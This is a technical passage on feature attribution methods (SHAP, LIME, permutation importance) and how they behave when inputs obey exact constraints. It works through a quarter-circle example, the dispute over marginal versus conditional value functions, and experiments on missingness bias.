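Every version of $f$ outputs 0.6 at the point (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the scores of $x$ and $y$ there, in that order, first as formulas and then for three values of $c$.

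| Method | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | $c = -1$ | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation or Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | $0.6 + 0.36c$ | $0.64c$ | 0.24, −0.64 | 0.60, 0 | 0.96, 0.64 |
| Ablation or Shapley, baseline (1, 0) | $-0.4 - 0.64c$ | $0.64c$ | 0.24, −0.64 | −0.40, 0 | −1.04, 0.64 |
| Shapley, evenly spread real angles | $-0.037 - 0.14c$ | $0.14c$ | 0.10, −0.14 | −0.04, 0 | −0.18, 0.14 |
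| LIME, very small neighbourhood | $1 + 1.2c$ | $1.6c$ | −0.2, −1.6 | 1, 0 | 2.2, 1.6 |

The first row comes from four runs of the model:

$$f(0, 0) = -c, \quad f(0.6, 0) = 0.6 - 0.64c, \quad f(0, 0.8) = -0.36c, \quad f(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6.$$

Adding $x$ changes the output by $0.6 + 0.36c$ whether or not $y$ is present, and adding $y$ always changes it by $0.64c$, so ablation and Shapley values agree. With $c = 0$, $y$ appears irrelevant. With $c = 1$, it appears to support the prediction two-thirds as strongly as $x$ does. With $c = -1$, it appears more important than $x$ and lowers the prediction. Yet all three models give the same outputs for real angles.

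The baseline (0, 0) is itself impossible, so the second row replaces it with (1, 0), which is the angle 0°. The scores now sum to −0.4 for every $c$, which is the true difference between the two predictions. How that difference is divided between the features still depends on $c$, because the method also runs the model on the impossible mixtures (0.6, 0) and (1, 0.8). A user who only checks that the scores sum correctly will miss this problem.

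Averaging over real data does not help either. If the background consists of angles spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, $x$ averages about 0.637, and $x^2$ and $y^2$ both average 0.5. The score of $x$ is therefore

$$(0.6 - 0.637) + c\,(0.36 - 0.5) \approx -0.037 - 0.14c,$$

and that of $y$ is $c\,(0.64 - 0.5) = 0.14c$. Every value that the method fills in comes from a real angle, but it is paired with a value kept from a different one. The numbers are smaller here mainly because 0.36 and 0.64 are fairly close to the average of 0.5. Even so, a $c$ below about −0.26 is enough to turn the score of $x$ from negative to positive. At the point (1, 0), the same background gives a score of $0.363 + 0.5c$ for $x$ and $-0.5c$ for $y$, so the choice of $c$ matters much more. Filling in only values of $y$ that fit the kept $x$ would avoid the impossible mixtures, though researchers disagree about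 whether this gives a better explanation.

LIME has the same problem even if it stays close to the point. Suppose that it draws its copies evenly in all directions from a very small neighbourhood of (0.6, 0.8) and fits a linear model without a penalty. Its coefficients are then the slopes of $f$ in the two coordinate directions, which are $1 + 2cx = 1 + 1.2c$ and $2cy = 1.6c$. But a real angle can only move along the circle. At (0.6, 0.8), the direction of increasing angle is (−0.8, 0.6), and the slope in that direction is

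$$-0.8\,(1 + 1.2c) + 0.6\,(1.6c) = -0.8.$$

The terms with $c$ cancel, so every version of the model has the same slope along the circle. The slope at right angles to the circle is $0.6 + 2c$, which can take any value. Each of LIME's two coefficients mixes these two slopes, so neither alone measures the effect of changing the angle. Some methods keep only the slope along the constraint surface.

Shrinking the neighbourhood further makes no difference. The outputs of the nearby copies approach 0.6, but LIME's coefficients measure the change in output per unit of distance, and that ratio does not shrink. An early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* described LIME as free of extrapolation because it uses the model's behaviour close to the data. This is reasonable if the data fill a region thick enough to contain a small neighbourhood. An exact constraint surface has no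 thickness, so almost all of LIME's copies lie off it, however small the neighbourhood.

### Whether a score can say anything about real cases

With a zero baseline, the score of $y$ is $0.64c$, so it can take any value. For example, setting $c$ to about 7.8 gives $y$ a score of 5 without changing the prediction for any real angle. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a broader result. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the set of functions the model could be, beyond what the prediction already reveals. SHAP with the marginal value function is never informative for a class of functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Whatever a function does on the data, its values elsewhere can be set to produce the given scores.

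The proof depends on how freely the functions can vary away from the data. A real training procedure doesn't choose among these functions at random and may well favour smooth or simple ones. Someone who knows what the procedure favours could therefore still learn something from the scores, but that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) seems to contradict this. It argues that two tree-based models with equivalent predictions have SHAP scores that become perfectly correlated as the amount of data grows, because both models converge to the same function. But the proof measures the distance between the models only over the data distribution, and SHAP with the marginal value function also runs them on inputs outside it. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, a tree that splits on $x_1$ and a tree that splits on $x_2$ at the same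 threshold make identical predictions on the data, but SHAP gives all the credit to a different feature in each tree. The paper does report perfect agreement in an experiment that removed the variation in training, but this may only be because the same algorithm, trained in the same way, makes the same arbitrary choice both times.

### Permutation and extrapolation

Hooker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for correlated data. They mainly criticize permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a data set and records how much the model's error grows. This method scores a feature over the whole data set instead of explaining a single prediction, but each shuffled row is a mixture like those in SHAP. They note that some implementations of Shapley values work similarly and can mislead in the same way.

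Shuffling treats each feature as something that can change alone, even when the function is fully known, and whether this is appropriate depends on the application. If the function was learned from data, the shuffled rows also force the model to extrapolate, that is, to predict far from its training data, and its errors there affect the score. In the worked example, a $y$ score of 0.64 correctly describes the formula with $c = 1$. If a network arrived at $c = 1$ by accident during training, the same score is not evidence about angles.

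To measure the second effect, Hooker and colleagues simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With 2,000 rows and independent features, permutation ranked the features correctly for random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models. They then set the correlation between two of the features with a weight of 1 to 0.9. For the forests and networks, permutation now ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for the linear models stayed correct. They conclude that permutation misleads only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible.

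A smaller simulation shows why this happens. The target depended only on $x_1$, but an irrelevant feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with it, so the data lay along a diagonal band and two corners of the square were almost empty. In the corner where $x_1$ is large and $x_2$ is small, a tree has to average training points from elsewhere. Some trees use points from the end of the band where both features are large, and others use points from the end where both are small. The forest's output in the corner therefore depends on $x_2$. Because shuffling puts many points in the corners, $x_2$ appears important.

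Neural networks failed differently, with predictions from 100 networks trained on data of this kind varying much more in the corners than near the band. Training a network several times and comparing the scores could expose the problem. This check is less useful for forests because the average of 100 forests still had the wrong shape in the corners.

A strong correlation between features is a less serious problem than an exact constraint. A large $x_1$ with a small $x_2$ is then rare but possible, so a larger data set will contain more such cases. In the simulations, adding data eliminated the excess importance when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong. Combinations that violate an exact constraint never occur, so collecting more data can't supply them.

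The exemption for linear models rests on a theorem that their permutation importance depends only on the feature's coefficient and spread. It therefore helps only if the data determine the coefficients, as they do at a correlation of 0.9. If two inputs are always equal, or if shares always sum to one, many sets of coefficients fit equally well, like the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) above. A curved constraint such as the quarter circle does not cause this problem for a linear model in $x$ and $y$, because no linear equation links the two.

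### How much distortion to expect

The size of the distortion depends on how the model extrapolates. Borgonovo and colleagues compared three models of Boston house prices: a linear regression with added products of pairs of features, a neural network and a random forest. The data had 506 records, with an average price of 22.5 in the data's units. For one house worth 8.8, the regression predicted 6.0, but SHAP gave the property-tax feature a score of 448. One of the mixed inputs behind that score had a predicted price of about −1,000. The scores for a house must add up to its prediction minus the average, so other features needed large negative scores to offset the tax score. Across the data, the scores for highway access went down to about −400.

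The regression was also the most accurate of the three on test data, explaining about 92% of the variation in price, compared with 85% for the network and 80% for the forest. Its test accuracy therefore gave no sign of how it would behave on impossible inputs. The models probably differ on these inputs because the regression multiplies features together, and the products can grow very large when unusual values are combined. A forest only averages prices from its training data, so it cannot predict a price outside their range.

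Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect overall on the network and the forest. It still affected the network somewhat, as ordinary shuffling gave highway access an importance about 300% higher than did one of their methods that preserves the dependence between features. Part of that gap has a cause other than extrapolation. If the other features largely predict highway access, shuffling that preserves this dependence changes it less, so its importance falls even if the model extrapolates perfectly.

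A model that is also correct on inputs outside the data gives undistorted scores. For example, a model that has learned how each of two thermometers in one room affects the target will correctly handle readings that disagree. It is less clear what a correct output would be for an impossible input. The cosine of an angle on the quarter circle equals both $x$ and $\sqrt{1 - y^2}$. With the baseline (1, 0), the formula $x$ attributes the entire change of −0.4 at (0.6, 0.8) to $x$, while the formula $\sqrt{1 - y^2}$ attributes it all to $y$. Both formulas are sensible descriptions of the cosine, so calling one set of scores correct requires a reason to prefer one formula, and measurements of angles cannot provide that reason.

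The distortion in the slopes also disappears if the model's output does not change in the direction that leads off the surface. The function $x/\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ equals $x$ on the circle and depends only on the angle elsewhere. At (0.6, 0.8) its slopes are 0.64 and −0.48, which combine to −0.8 along the circle and to zero at right angles to it, so a LIME fit in a very small neighbourhood reflects only changes that can happen. The benefit is less clear for larger replacements. Replacing 0.6 with 1 gives the impossible input (1, 0.8), for which the model returns 0.78, the correct cosine for that point's angle of about 39°. The output is reasonable, but neither the input being explained nor the baseline has that angle.

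## The dispute over which inputs an explanation may use

SHAP needs a number for every coalition, and the rule that supplies it decides whether the model ever runs on an impossible case. Suppose that a method explains the point (0.6, 0.8) on the quarter circle and keeps $x = 0.6$ while it treats $y$ as absent. The marginal value function pairs 0.6 with the $y$ of every angle in the data and averages the outputs, so almost all of the pairs lie off the circle. The conditional value function uses only the $y$ that occurs together with $x = 0.6$, which is 0.8. A manifold-restricted value function forms the same pairs as the marginal one but discards those outside a chosen region $Z$ around the data. In symbols, the restricted one is

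$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr],$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ comes from the data without regard to $x_S$. All three value functions have their defenders, who want different things from an explanation.

### Impossible inputs as legitimate probes

The main defence of the marginal value function comes from causal inference. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguished the true features of an object from the numbers that a program receives. The two normally agree, but they don't have to. The cosine and sine of an angle must give a point on the unit circle, while the program also returns an output for 0.6 and 0.6. Janzing and colleagues study how the program's inputs cause its output, and inside the program no input affects another.

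Someone who observes that $x$ is 0.6 also learns that $y$ is 0.8, but setting the input $x$ to 0.6 leaves $y$ unchanged and gives no information about it. Calculating the effect of setting $x$ therefore requires averaging over $y$ without regard to $x$, as the marginal value function does. On this view, Lundberg and Lee reached the right expression when they replaced the conditional average with the marginal one, although they regarded it as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues objected to later attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more closely.

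Their example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, whose two inputs are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. At (1, 1), the marginal value function gives $x_1$ a score of ½ and $x_2$ a score of 0. The conditional value function gives each input a score of ¼, although the model does not use $x_2$.

A nonzero score for $x_2$ seems to contradict one of the four axioms that, according to *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), only the Shapley value satisfies. That axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that is completely disconnected from the model's output. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the value function, not the model. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from ½ to 1, so $x_2$ contributes to the conditional value function.

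In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same effect in a linear model they trained to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the other seven also had non-zero conditional Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that in a fairness audit, such scores could lead a reader to believe that a model uses a feature it was required to ignore.

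Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Shapley values with a single baseline, and they prove that only this method meets a certain list of conditions. For example, a feature the model doesn't use must score zero, and changing a feature's units must not change the scores if the baseline is converted too. But none of the conditions concerns whether the inputs are possible, so the proof can't settle this dispute. They acknowledge that their method is likely to construct "more unrealistic inputs" than Integrated Gradients, such as photographs with some pixels replaced by black ones.

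The experiments of Janzing and colleagues don't settle the dispute either. They compared the marginal and conditional value functions on linear models and took $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ as the correct score. That formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the comparison shows how far the conditional scores are from the marginal ones, but not which are right.

Stiller and colleagues reason similarly about physics. They don't require masked inputs to satisfy boundary conditions, because the scores explain only the surrogate model, the network that stands in for the equation. This is sound if an engineer wants to find flaws in the surrogate. For example, changing the input at a single point is a good way to find out whether the network simply copies that input to its output there. But they also want explanations to help users judge predictions of structural loads and weather,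 which concern physically possible states. They acknowledge that their zero baseline sometimes introduces "physically implausible artifacts" that hinder the network's prediction, but an implausible input would be no worse than any other if only the network's function mattered.

Impossible combinations can also reach a model in practice. A weather model might read wind speed and the two wind components from separate instruments. If the speed instrument fails and sends zero while the wind is blowing, the model receives a combination that no wind could produce. Someone who wants to know what the model would then predict needs the inputs that the conditional value function leaves out. This argument is weaker if the same code computes a sine and a cosine from one recorded angle, because a faulty angle still gives a point on the unit circle.

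### Possible inputs only

The case for the conditional value function starts from the inputs that the model will receive in use. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland (2019) developed ways to estimate this function when features are dependent, and presented them as more accurate approximations to Shapley values. One of these methods, as Janzing and colleagues describe it, gives more weight to rows of data that are closer to the explained case on the kept features. It then combines the case's values for the kept features with each row's values for the absent features.

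Even this method can produce points slightly off the circle. A row with $x = 0.62$ has $y \approx 0.785$, and if the method combines that $y$ with the kept $x = 0.6$, the squares sum to 0.976 instead of 1. The argument for possible inputs therefore applies fully to the exact conditional value function but only roughly to such an estimate.

Frye and colleagues argue that two models that agree on all possible inputs behave identically in use and should get the same explanation. The family $f = x + c\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ shows how the conditional value function achieves this. Let the angles be spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, and take the point (0.6, 0.8) again. The four coalitions have the values

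$$v(\text{none}) = \tfrac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.637, \qquad v(x) = v(y) = v(x, y) = 0.6,$$

because either coordinate alone determines the point. Whichever feature comes first changes the value by −0.037, and the other then changes nothing. Each therefore gets about −0.018, for every $c$, since the term with $c$ is zero at every point the method uses. The marginal scores for the same angles depend on $c$.

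With $c = 0$ the model is $x$, yet $y$ still gets half the credit. Janzing and colleagues would call this an error. But on the circle, $\sqrt{1 - y^2}$ gives the same outputs without using $x$, so whether a feature is "unused" depends on the choice of formula. The objection is therefore much weaker when the constraint is exact.

The objection to conditional scores still applies when the features are only correlated. Two thermometers in a room can disagree, and when they do, it matters that a model ignores one of them. Conditional scores that credit the ignored thermometer can then mislead a reader about real cases, not just about a formula. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether an input such as (1, 0) in the example of Janzing and colleagues is impossible or merely absent from the data.

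The same disagreement appears in fairness audits. A model that doesn't use a person's sex as an input can still reproduce a bias if other features reveal that person's sex. Conditional scores credit sex in this case, which Frye and colleagues consider an advantage because the scores reflect the information a feature carries. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure. An auditor who must establish whether the model uses sex as an input needs sex to score zero here, but an auditor who must establish whether decisions vary with sex does not.

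Conditional scores have another weakness, which is easy to miss. On the quarter circle, the calculation above works for any model, and each feature always gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(x, y) - \text{average output}\bigr).$$

The scores therefore add no information beyond the prediction and the average output. They also depend on how many redundant columns the table has. If a modeller adds the angle as a third input, each of the three features gets a third of the difference, and the score of $x$ changes from −0.018 to −0.012 although the predictions stay the same.

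Sundararajan and Najmi found that limited data can produce equal scores too. Continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly, so a method that uses only rows with the same value often has just the row being explained. Every feature then seems to determine the output completely, so all get the same score, even if the features are independent. Including rows with similar values reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose this.

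### Two compromises

Taufiq and colleagues tried to keep the causal reading of the marginal value function without letting the model's behaviour far from the data affect the scores. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the restricted value function $v_Z$, which averages the model's output over only those of the usual mixtures that lie inside $Z$. They proved that, among rules that ignore the model outside $Z$, this one draws its inputs from a distribution as close as possible to the one that results from setting the kept features.

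The definition requires an open region that the mixtures reach with positive probability, so an exact circle does not qualify. If $x$ is 0.6 and $y$ comes from a randomly chosen angle, the pair has zero probability of lying exactly on the circle. The circle must first be widened into a band, such as all points where $x^2 + y^2$ is within 0.1 of 1. The table compares the results at (0.6, 0.8) for the model $x + c\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$, again with evenly spread angles.

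| Value function | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $-0.037 - 0.14c$ | $0.14c$ |
| Restricted, $x^2 + y^2$ within 0.3 of 1 | $0.006 + 0.029c$ | $-0.043 - 0.029c$ |
| Restricted, $x^2 + y^2$ within 0.1 of 1 | $-0.016 + 0.002c$ | $-0.020 - 0.002c$ |
| Conditional | $-0.018$ | $-0.018$ |

The narrow band almost removes the influence of $c$, but its scores are close to the conditional ones, including the credit for $y$ when the model is just $x$. With the wider band and $c = 0$, nearly all the credit goes to $y$, which the model doesn't use, and the score of $x$ changes sign. A compromise between two value functions can therefore give scores that don't lie between theirs. Here $y$ appears to lower the output because fixing it at 0.8 leaves only values of $x$ between about 0.24 and 0.81 inside the band, and their average is 0.55, well below the overall average of 0.64.

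Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a larger region $Z$ makes the scores more sensitive to the model's behaviour far from the data, while a smaller one makes them less accurate as causal effects, especially if the data are low-dimensional. They prove that unused features score zero if $Z$ is a box containing all the data. But every mixture then lies inside $Z$, so the method discards nothing and the scores are the marginal ones. The guarantee therefore does not help with the constraints that cause the problem.

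They also defend giving credit to unused features in other cases. A model that equals $f$ inside $Z$ and zero outside it depends on every feature that helps determine the boundary of $Z$, even though the two models are identical inside $Z$. Frye and colleagues make essentially the same argument for the conditional value function.

Yeh and colleagues proposed multiplying the model's output by the density $p$ of the data, a measure of how common an input is:

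$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $b$ is the baseline. Rare mixtures then count for little. They set out conditions for a value function, including one that limits the influence of changes to the model where data are rare, and proved that only this product satisfies them.

However, the scores explain $f \times p$ instead of $f$. They add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(b)p(b)$, which is not the difference between two predictions. Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample. Let $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, and let the two features be independent and follow standard normal distributions. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels $f$. The product $f \times p$ therefore depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ scores zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

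An exact constraint causes a further difficulty, because data on a curve have no ordinary density. The simplest substitute for $p$ is 1 for admissible inputs and 0 for the others. Suppose the model is $x + z$, where $z$ can vary freely, and the input (0.6, 0.8, 1) is compared with the baseline (1, 0, 0). Changing $z$ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output. But in a third of the orders, $z$ is added when only one of $x$ and $y$ is present, and the value is then 0 both before and after. The score of $z$ is therefore ⅔ instead of 1. This substitute counts impossible inputs as real cases with an output of zero, which distorts the score of $z$ even though the constraint does not involve $z$.

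Yeh and colleagues also dispute the claim that conditional scores are safe from manipulation. If the kept values are themselves unusual, the average covers only rare cases, and someone could change the model's outputs for those cases with little effect on its test accuracy. This objection is fair for inputs that are rare but possible, but it does not extend to impossible inputs, which have no weight in an exact conditional average.

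### The function, its use or nature

Researchers often describe the choice as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data", a distinction Chen and colleagues drew in 2020. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) still use it in *ExplainerPFN*. Their system estimates attributions from a table of inputs and predictions without running the model. Models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so the system cannot recover the scores of one particular model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim for explanations that are true to the data.

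The phrase "true to the data" covers two questions that scientists need to keep apart. One is how a model uses the information in real cases, and the other is how nature works. Frye and colleagues show where the two come closest. If a classifier's output becomes the true probability of an outcome, the conditional value function becomes

$$v(S) = p(\text{outcome} \mid x_S),$$

the probability of the outcome given the kept features. The scores then describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. But prediction is not causation, even with a perfect model. A falling barometer predicts a storm and would get credit for it, although holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm.

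*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses the question about nature more directly. Because a change in one feature may cause a change in another, it divides each feature's total effect into a direct and an indirect part. For example, warming a parcel of air without adding water lowers its relative humidity, and a causal explanation of warming's effect should include that drop. The marginal value function leaves out this drop because it fills in humidity without regard to temperature. The conditional one uses the humidity that usually accompanies warm air in the data, which may reflect the season or the wind direction as well as the warming. To separate these influences, a user has to know what causes what, and can't learn that from the model.

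Even a causal diagram does not justify separate scores for inputs linked by a geometric identity. The sine and cosine of a direction both follow from its angle, and neither causes the other, so it is more natural to ask how the model's output changes with the angle.

Both sides can be right about the same model. Janzing and colleagues are right that the marginal value function describes what a program does with its inputs, but this may have no bearing on any real case, as Frye and colleagues argue. A scientist who trains a network on measurements to learn about the measured system, rather than the network, needs further assumptions with either value function.

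### Why possible inputs are not enough

Even if every input is possible, the scores may not show how the model behaves near the explained case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP with the marginal value function and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

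In the theorem, a user sees only the scores and must decide which of two descriptions fits the model near the explained point, for instance that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The user's lowest probability of deciding correctly among all models that fit the first description, plus the lowest among all models that fit the second, is at most one, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

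Three conditions must hold. The feature must be able to vary over an interval around its current value. Some of the baseline data must lie outside the small window in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. The class of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the window with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and for them the scores do reveal the direction.

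The proof changes the model outside the window, which changes the average output and therefore the score, but leaves everything inside the window the same. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any score can therefore occur with any local behaviour. This worst-case result doesn't mean that scores are useless for every trained network. But they also proved a result for typical members of a very simple family, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline, the score and the slope differ in sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

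The failure can occur even when every input is possible. Suppose a model takes a single input, an angle $\theta$ spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. Every value in that range is possible, and the marginal and conditional value functions are the same. At 45 degrees, the models $\theta$ and $90 - \theta$ both output 45, which is also the average output of each. The angle's score is therefore zero in both models, even though the output rises by one per degree in the first and falls by one per degree in the second.

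Conditional SHAP with several dependent features falls outside the theorem because it isn't linear in the required sense. An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows this. Nearly all of their data are split evenly between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), and they explain a rare case at (5, 5). For the model $y^2$, where $y$ is the only input, $y$ scores 22.5. For the model $x + y^2$, the conditional score of $y$ falls to 13.25, because the method now splits the credit between $x$ and $y$.

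Conditional SHAP scores can be uninformative even when the theorem doesn't apply. If the two models of the angle take its cosine and sine as inputs instead, conditional SHAP gives both features a score of zero in both models, because each feature gets half the difference between the prediction and the average, which is zero here. The local question that Bilodeau and colleagues pose also needs rewording for constrained inputs. They change one feature and hold the others fixed, which moves the input off the circle. A question about a change of angle would respect the constraint, but the conditional scores don't answer that question either.

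Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing it by running the model many times near the case of interest. They estimate that detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs for 90% reliability under their assumptions, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. An exact constraint can reduce the number of runs, because only the directions it allows need testing. For example, the point (0.6, 0.8) on the unit circle has an angle of about 53 degrees. Running the model $x + c\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ at 52 and 54 degrees gives 0.616 and 0.588 for every $c$, so two runs on possible inputs show that the output falls there as the angle grows.

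## Experiments on how models respond to altered inputs

Several groups have measured how trained models respond to altered inputs, mostly using photographs, medical scans and ordinary tabular data. They found that models react to the alteration itself, often strongly. The experiments can't show how large this effect is when an altered input breaks a physical law, because few of the inputs they use obey one.

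### Missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested a network trained to recognise tumours in brain scans. It correctly reported a tumour when it received a whole scan or only some of the relevant parts. But when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible, it classified the scan as healthy. The errors went in the same direction across the data, even when the researchers left the central patches intact, where a tumour is most likely to be. Such a systematic shift is called missingness bias.

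Attribution scores include any shift in the model's output caused by the alteration itself. If blacking out an empty corner of a scan lowers the predicted probability of a tumour from 0.9 to 0.4, ablation gives the corner a score of 0.5, although the corner contains no information about the tumour. LIME and SHAP black out many patches at a time, so the shift may affect most of the outputs they use.

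To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class before and after ablation. If $p_k$ is the share of whole inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of ablated inputs, the bias is

$$\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the shares stay the same. If a model calls 50% of whole scans healthy but 80% of ablated ones, the bias is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$.

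The measure misses errors that cancel out, such as ten tumours labelled healthy and ten healthy scans labelled tumours. It also counts some reasonable changes as bias, since "healthy" is a sensible answer if the black patches cover the tumour. It is therefore better suited to comparing two models on the same ablations than to judging one model alone.

Their correction, MCal, adjusts the model's output without changing the model. A classifier produces one raw score per class, and MCal replaces this list of scores, $z$, with $Wz + b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that the corrected output for an ablated input matches, as closely as possible, the class the model predicted for the whole input. The brain scans have four classes (three types of tumour and no tumour), so the correction has only 20 adjustable numbers. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar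 and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of ablation.

The experiments tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three image sets, two sets of examination questions and three tabular sets. MCal reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009 in one image set, while filling the patches with the average colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097. In one tabular set, MCal reduced the bias from 0.10 to 0.00002, whereas the model's built-in handling of missing values raised it to 0.21. Retraining the model on ablated inputs, which takes much more computation, reduced the bias to 0.0007 for the brain scans and to about 0.006 for each tabular set. MCal often did better than retraining, but this depended on using a separate correction for each level of ablation. A single correction for all levels usually did worse.

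Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP give better explanations of the corrected model. Their test keeps the highest-scoring features of a brain scan, ablates the rest and measures how much of the model's confidence remains. This is weaker evidence than the fall in bias, because the correction was fitted to handle the same kind of ablation that the test uses. A corrected model should therefore do better on the test even if the feature ranking has not improved.

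They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in the output that needs no deep repair. That may hold for these classifiers, though they accept that other kinds of model may be harder to correct. MCal estimates which class the model would predict for the whole input from its output for the ablated one. This resembles the conditional value function, but MCal uses only the model's outputs and not the features, which may make the bias harder to correct when the inputs obey an exact constraint.

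A similar correction only partly works for a model that predicts a number, such as $x + (x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ on the quarter circle. With $x$ kept at 0.6, the mixtures (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1) give outputs of −0.04 and 0.96, while the only point on the quarter circle with that $x$ gives 0.6. A linear correction that turned both outputs into 0.6 would turn every output into 0.6. A linear correction can therefore remove an overall drift, but not errors that differ from one impossible input to the next.

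In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for the kinds of altered input that explanation methods use.

### Photographs that turn into crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole picture and so can't skip any part of it. When they blacked out square patches at random, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in black squares looks a little like. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the changed predictions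 had little to do with the original object.

LIME explanations of this network depended heavily on the fill colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The patches agreed almost as poorly as random selections would.

The researchers then tested whether LIME's top patches mattered to the network. They removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed, using four rankings: LIME's ranking for the network itself, its ranking for a second network of the same design, its ranking for a network of a different design, and a random one. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. This test also used black patches, and the network's reaction to them probably hid a real difference between the rankings, because the network's own LIME ranking did best after the researchers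 retrained the network with half of the patches removed.

Their preferred solution was a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches and can leave some out instead of painting them black. Its predictions stayed stable or at least related to the picture, and its own LIME ranking clearly beat the other three. Its LIME scores were the same for every fill colour simply because it doesn't use one. But Sridhar and colleagues later found that a transformer modified to leave out patches still had a bias of 0.15 on the image set where MCal reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009.

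### Separating lost information from unfamiliar inputs

A fall in accuracy after ablation can have two causes. The model may have lost information that it needed, or it may be unable to cope with an input unlike anything in its training. An earlier experiment separated the two by retraining. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, chosen at random, with the average colour. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of the permutation study.)

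| Network and photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on intact photographs | 76.68% |
| Trained on intact photographs, tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Trained and tested with 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

With only a tenth of the pixels left, accuracy fell by about 76 percentage points without retraining. Retraining recovered 63 of those points, so most of the fall occurred because the altered pictures looked unlike those the model was trained on. The remaining pixels still contained enough information to recognise most objects.

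The usual test of an attribution method was to remove the pixels with the highest scores, without retraining the model, and see how quickly accuracy fell. An experiment on a small artificial dataset showed how badly this can mislead. Only four of the dataset's 16 features were informative, and the features were deliberately ranked in the wrong order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

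They then applied the check with retraining to 18 attribution methods on three sets of photographs, training five new networks for each setting. Three basic methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels, although all three had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better than random. All 18 methods use the slopes of the network's output, so the experiment doesn't directly test how SHAP or LIME would rank. But SHAP and LIME rely on how a model responds to ablated inputs without retraining, and the experiment shows that this response can be almost entirely due to the inputs being unfamiliar.

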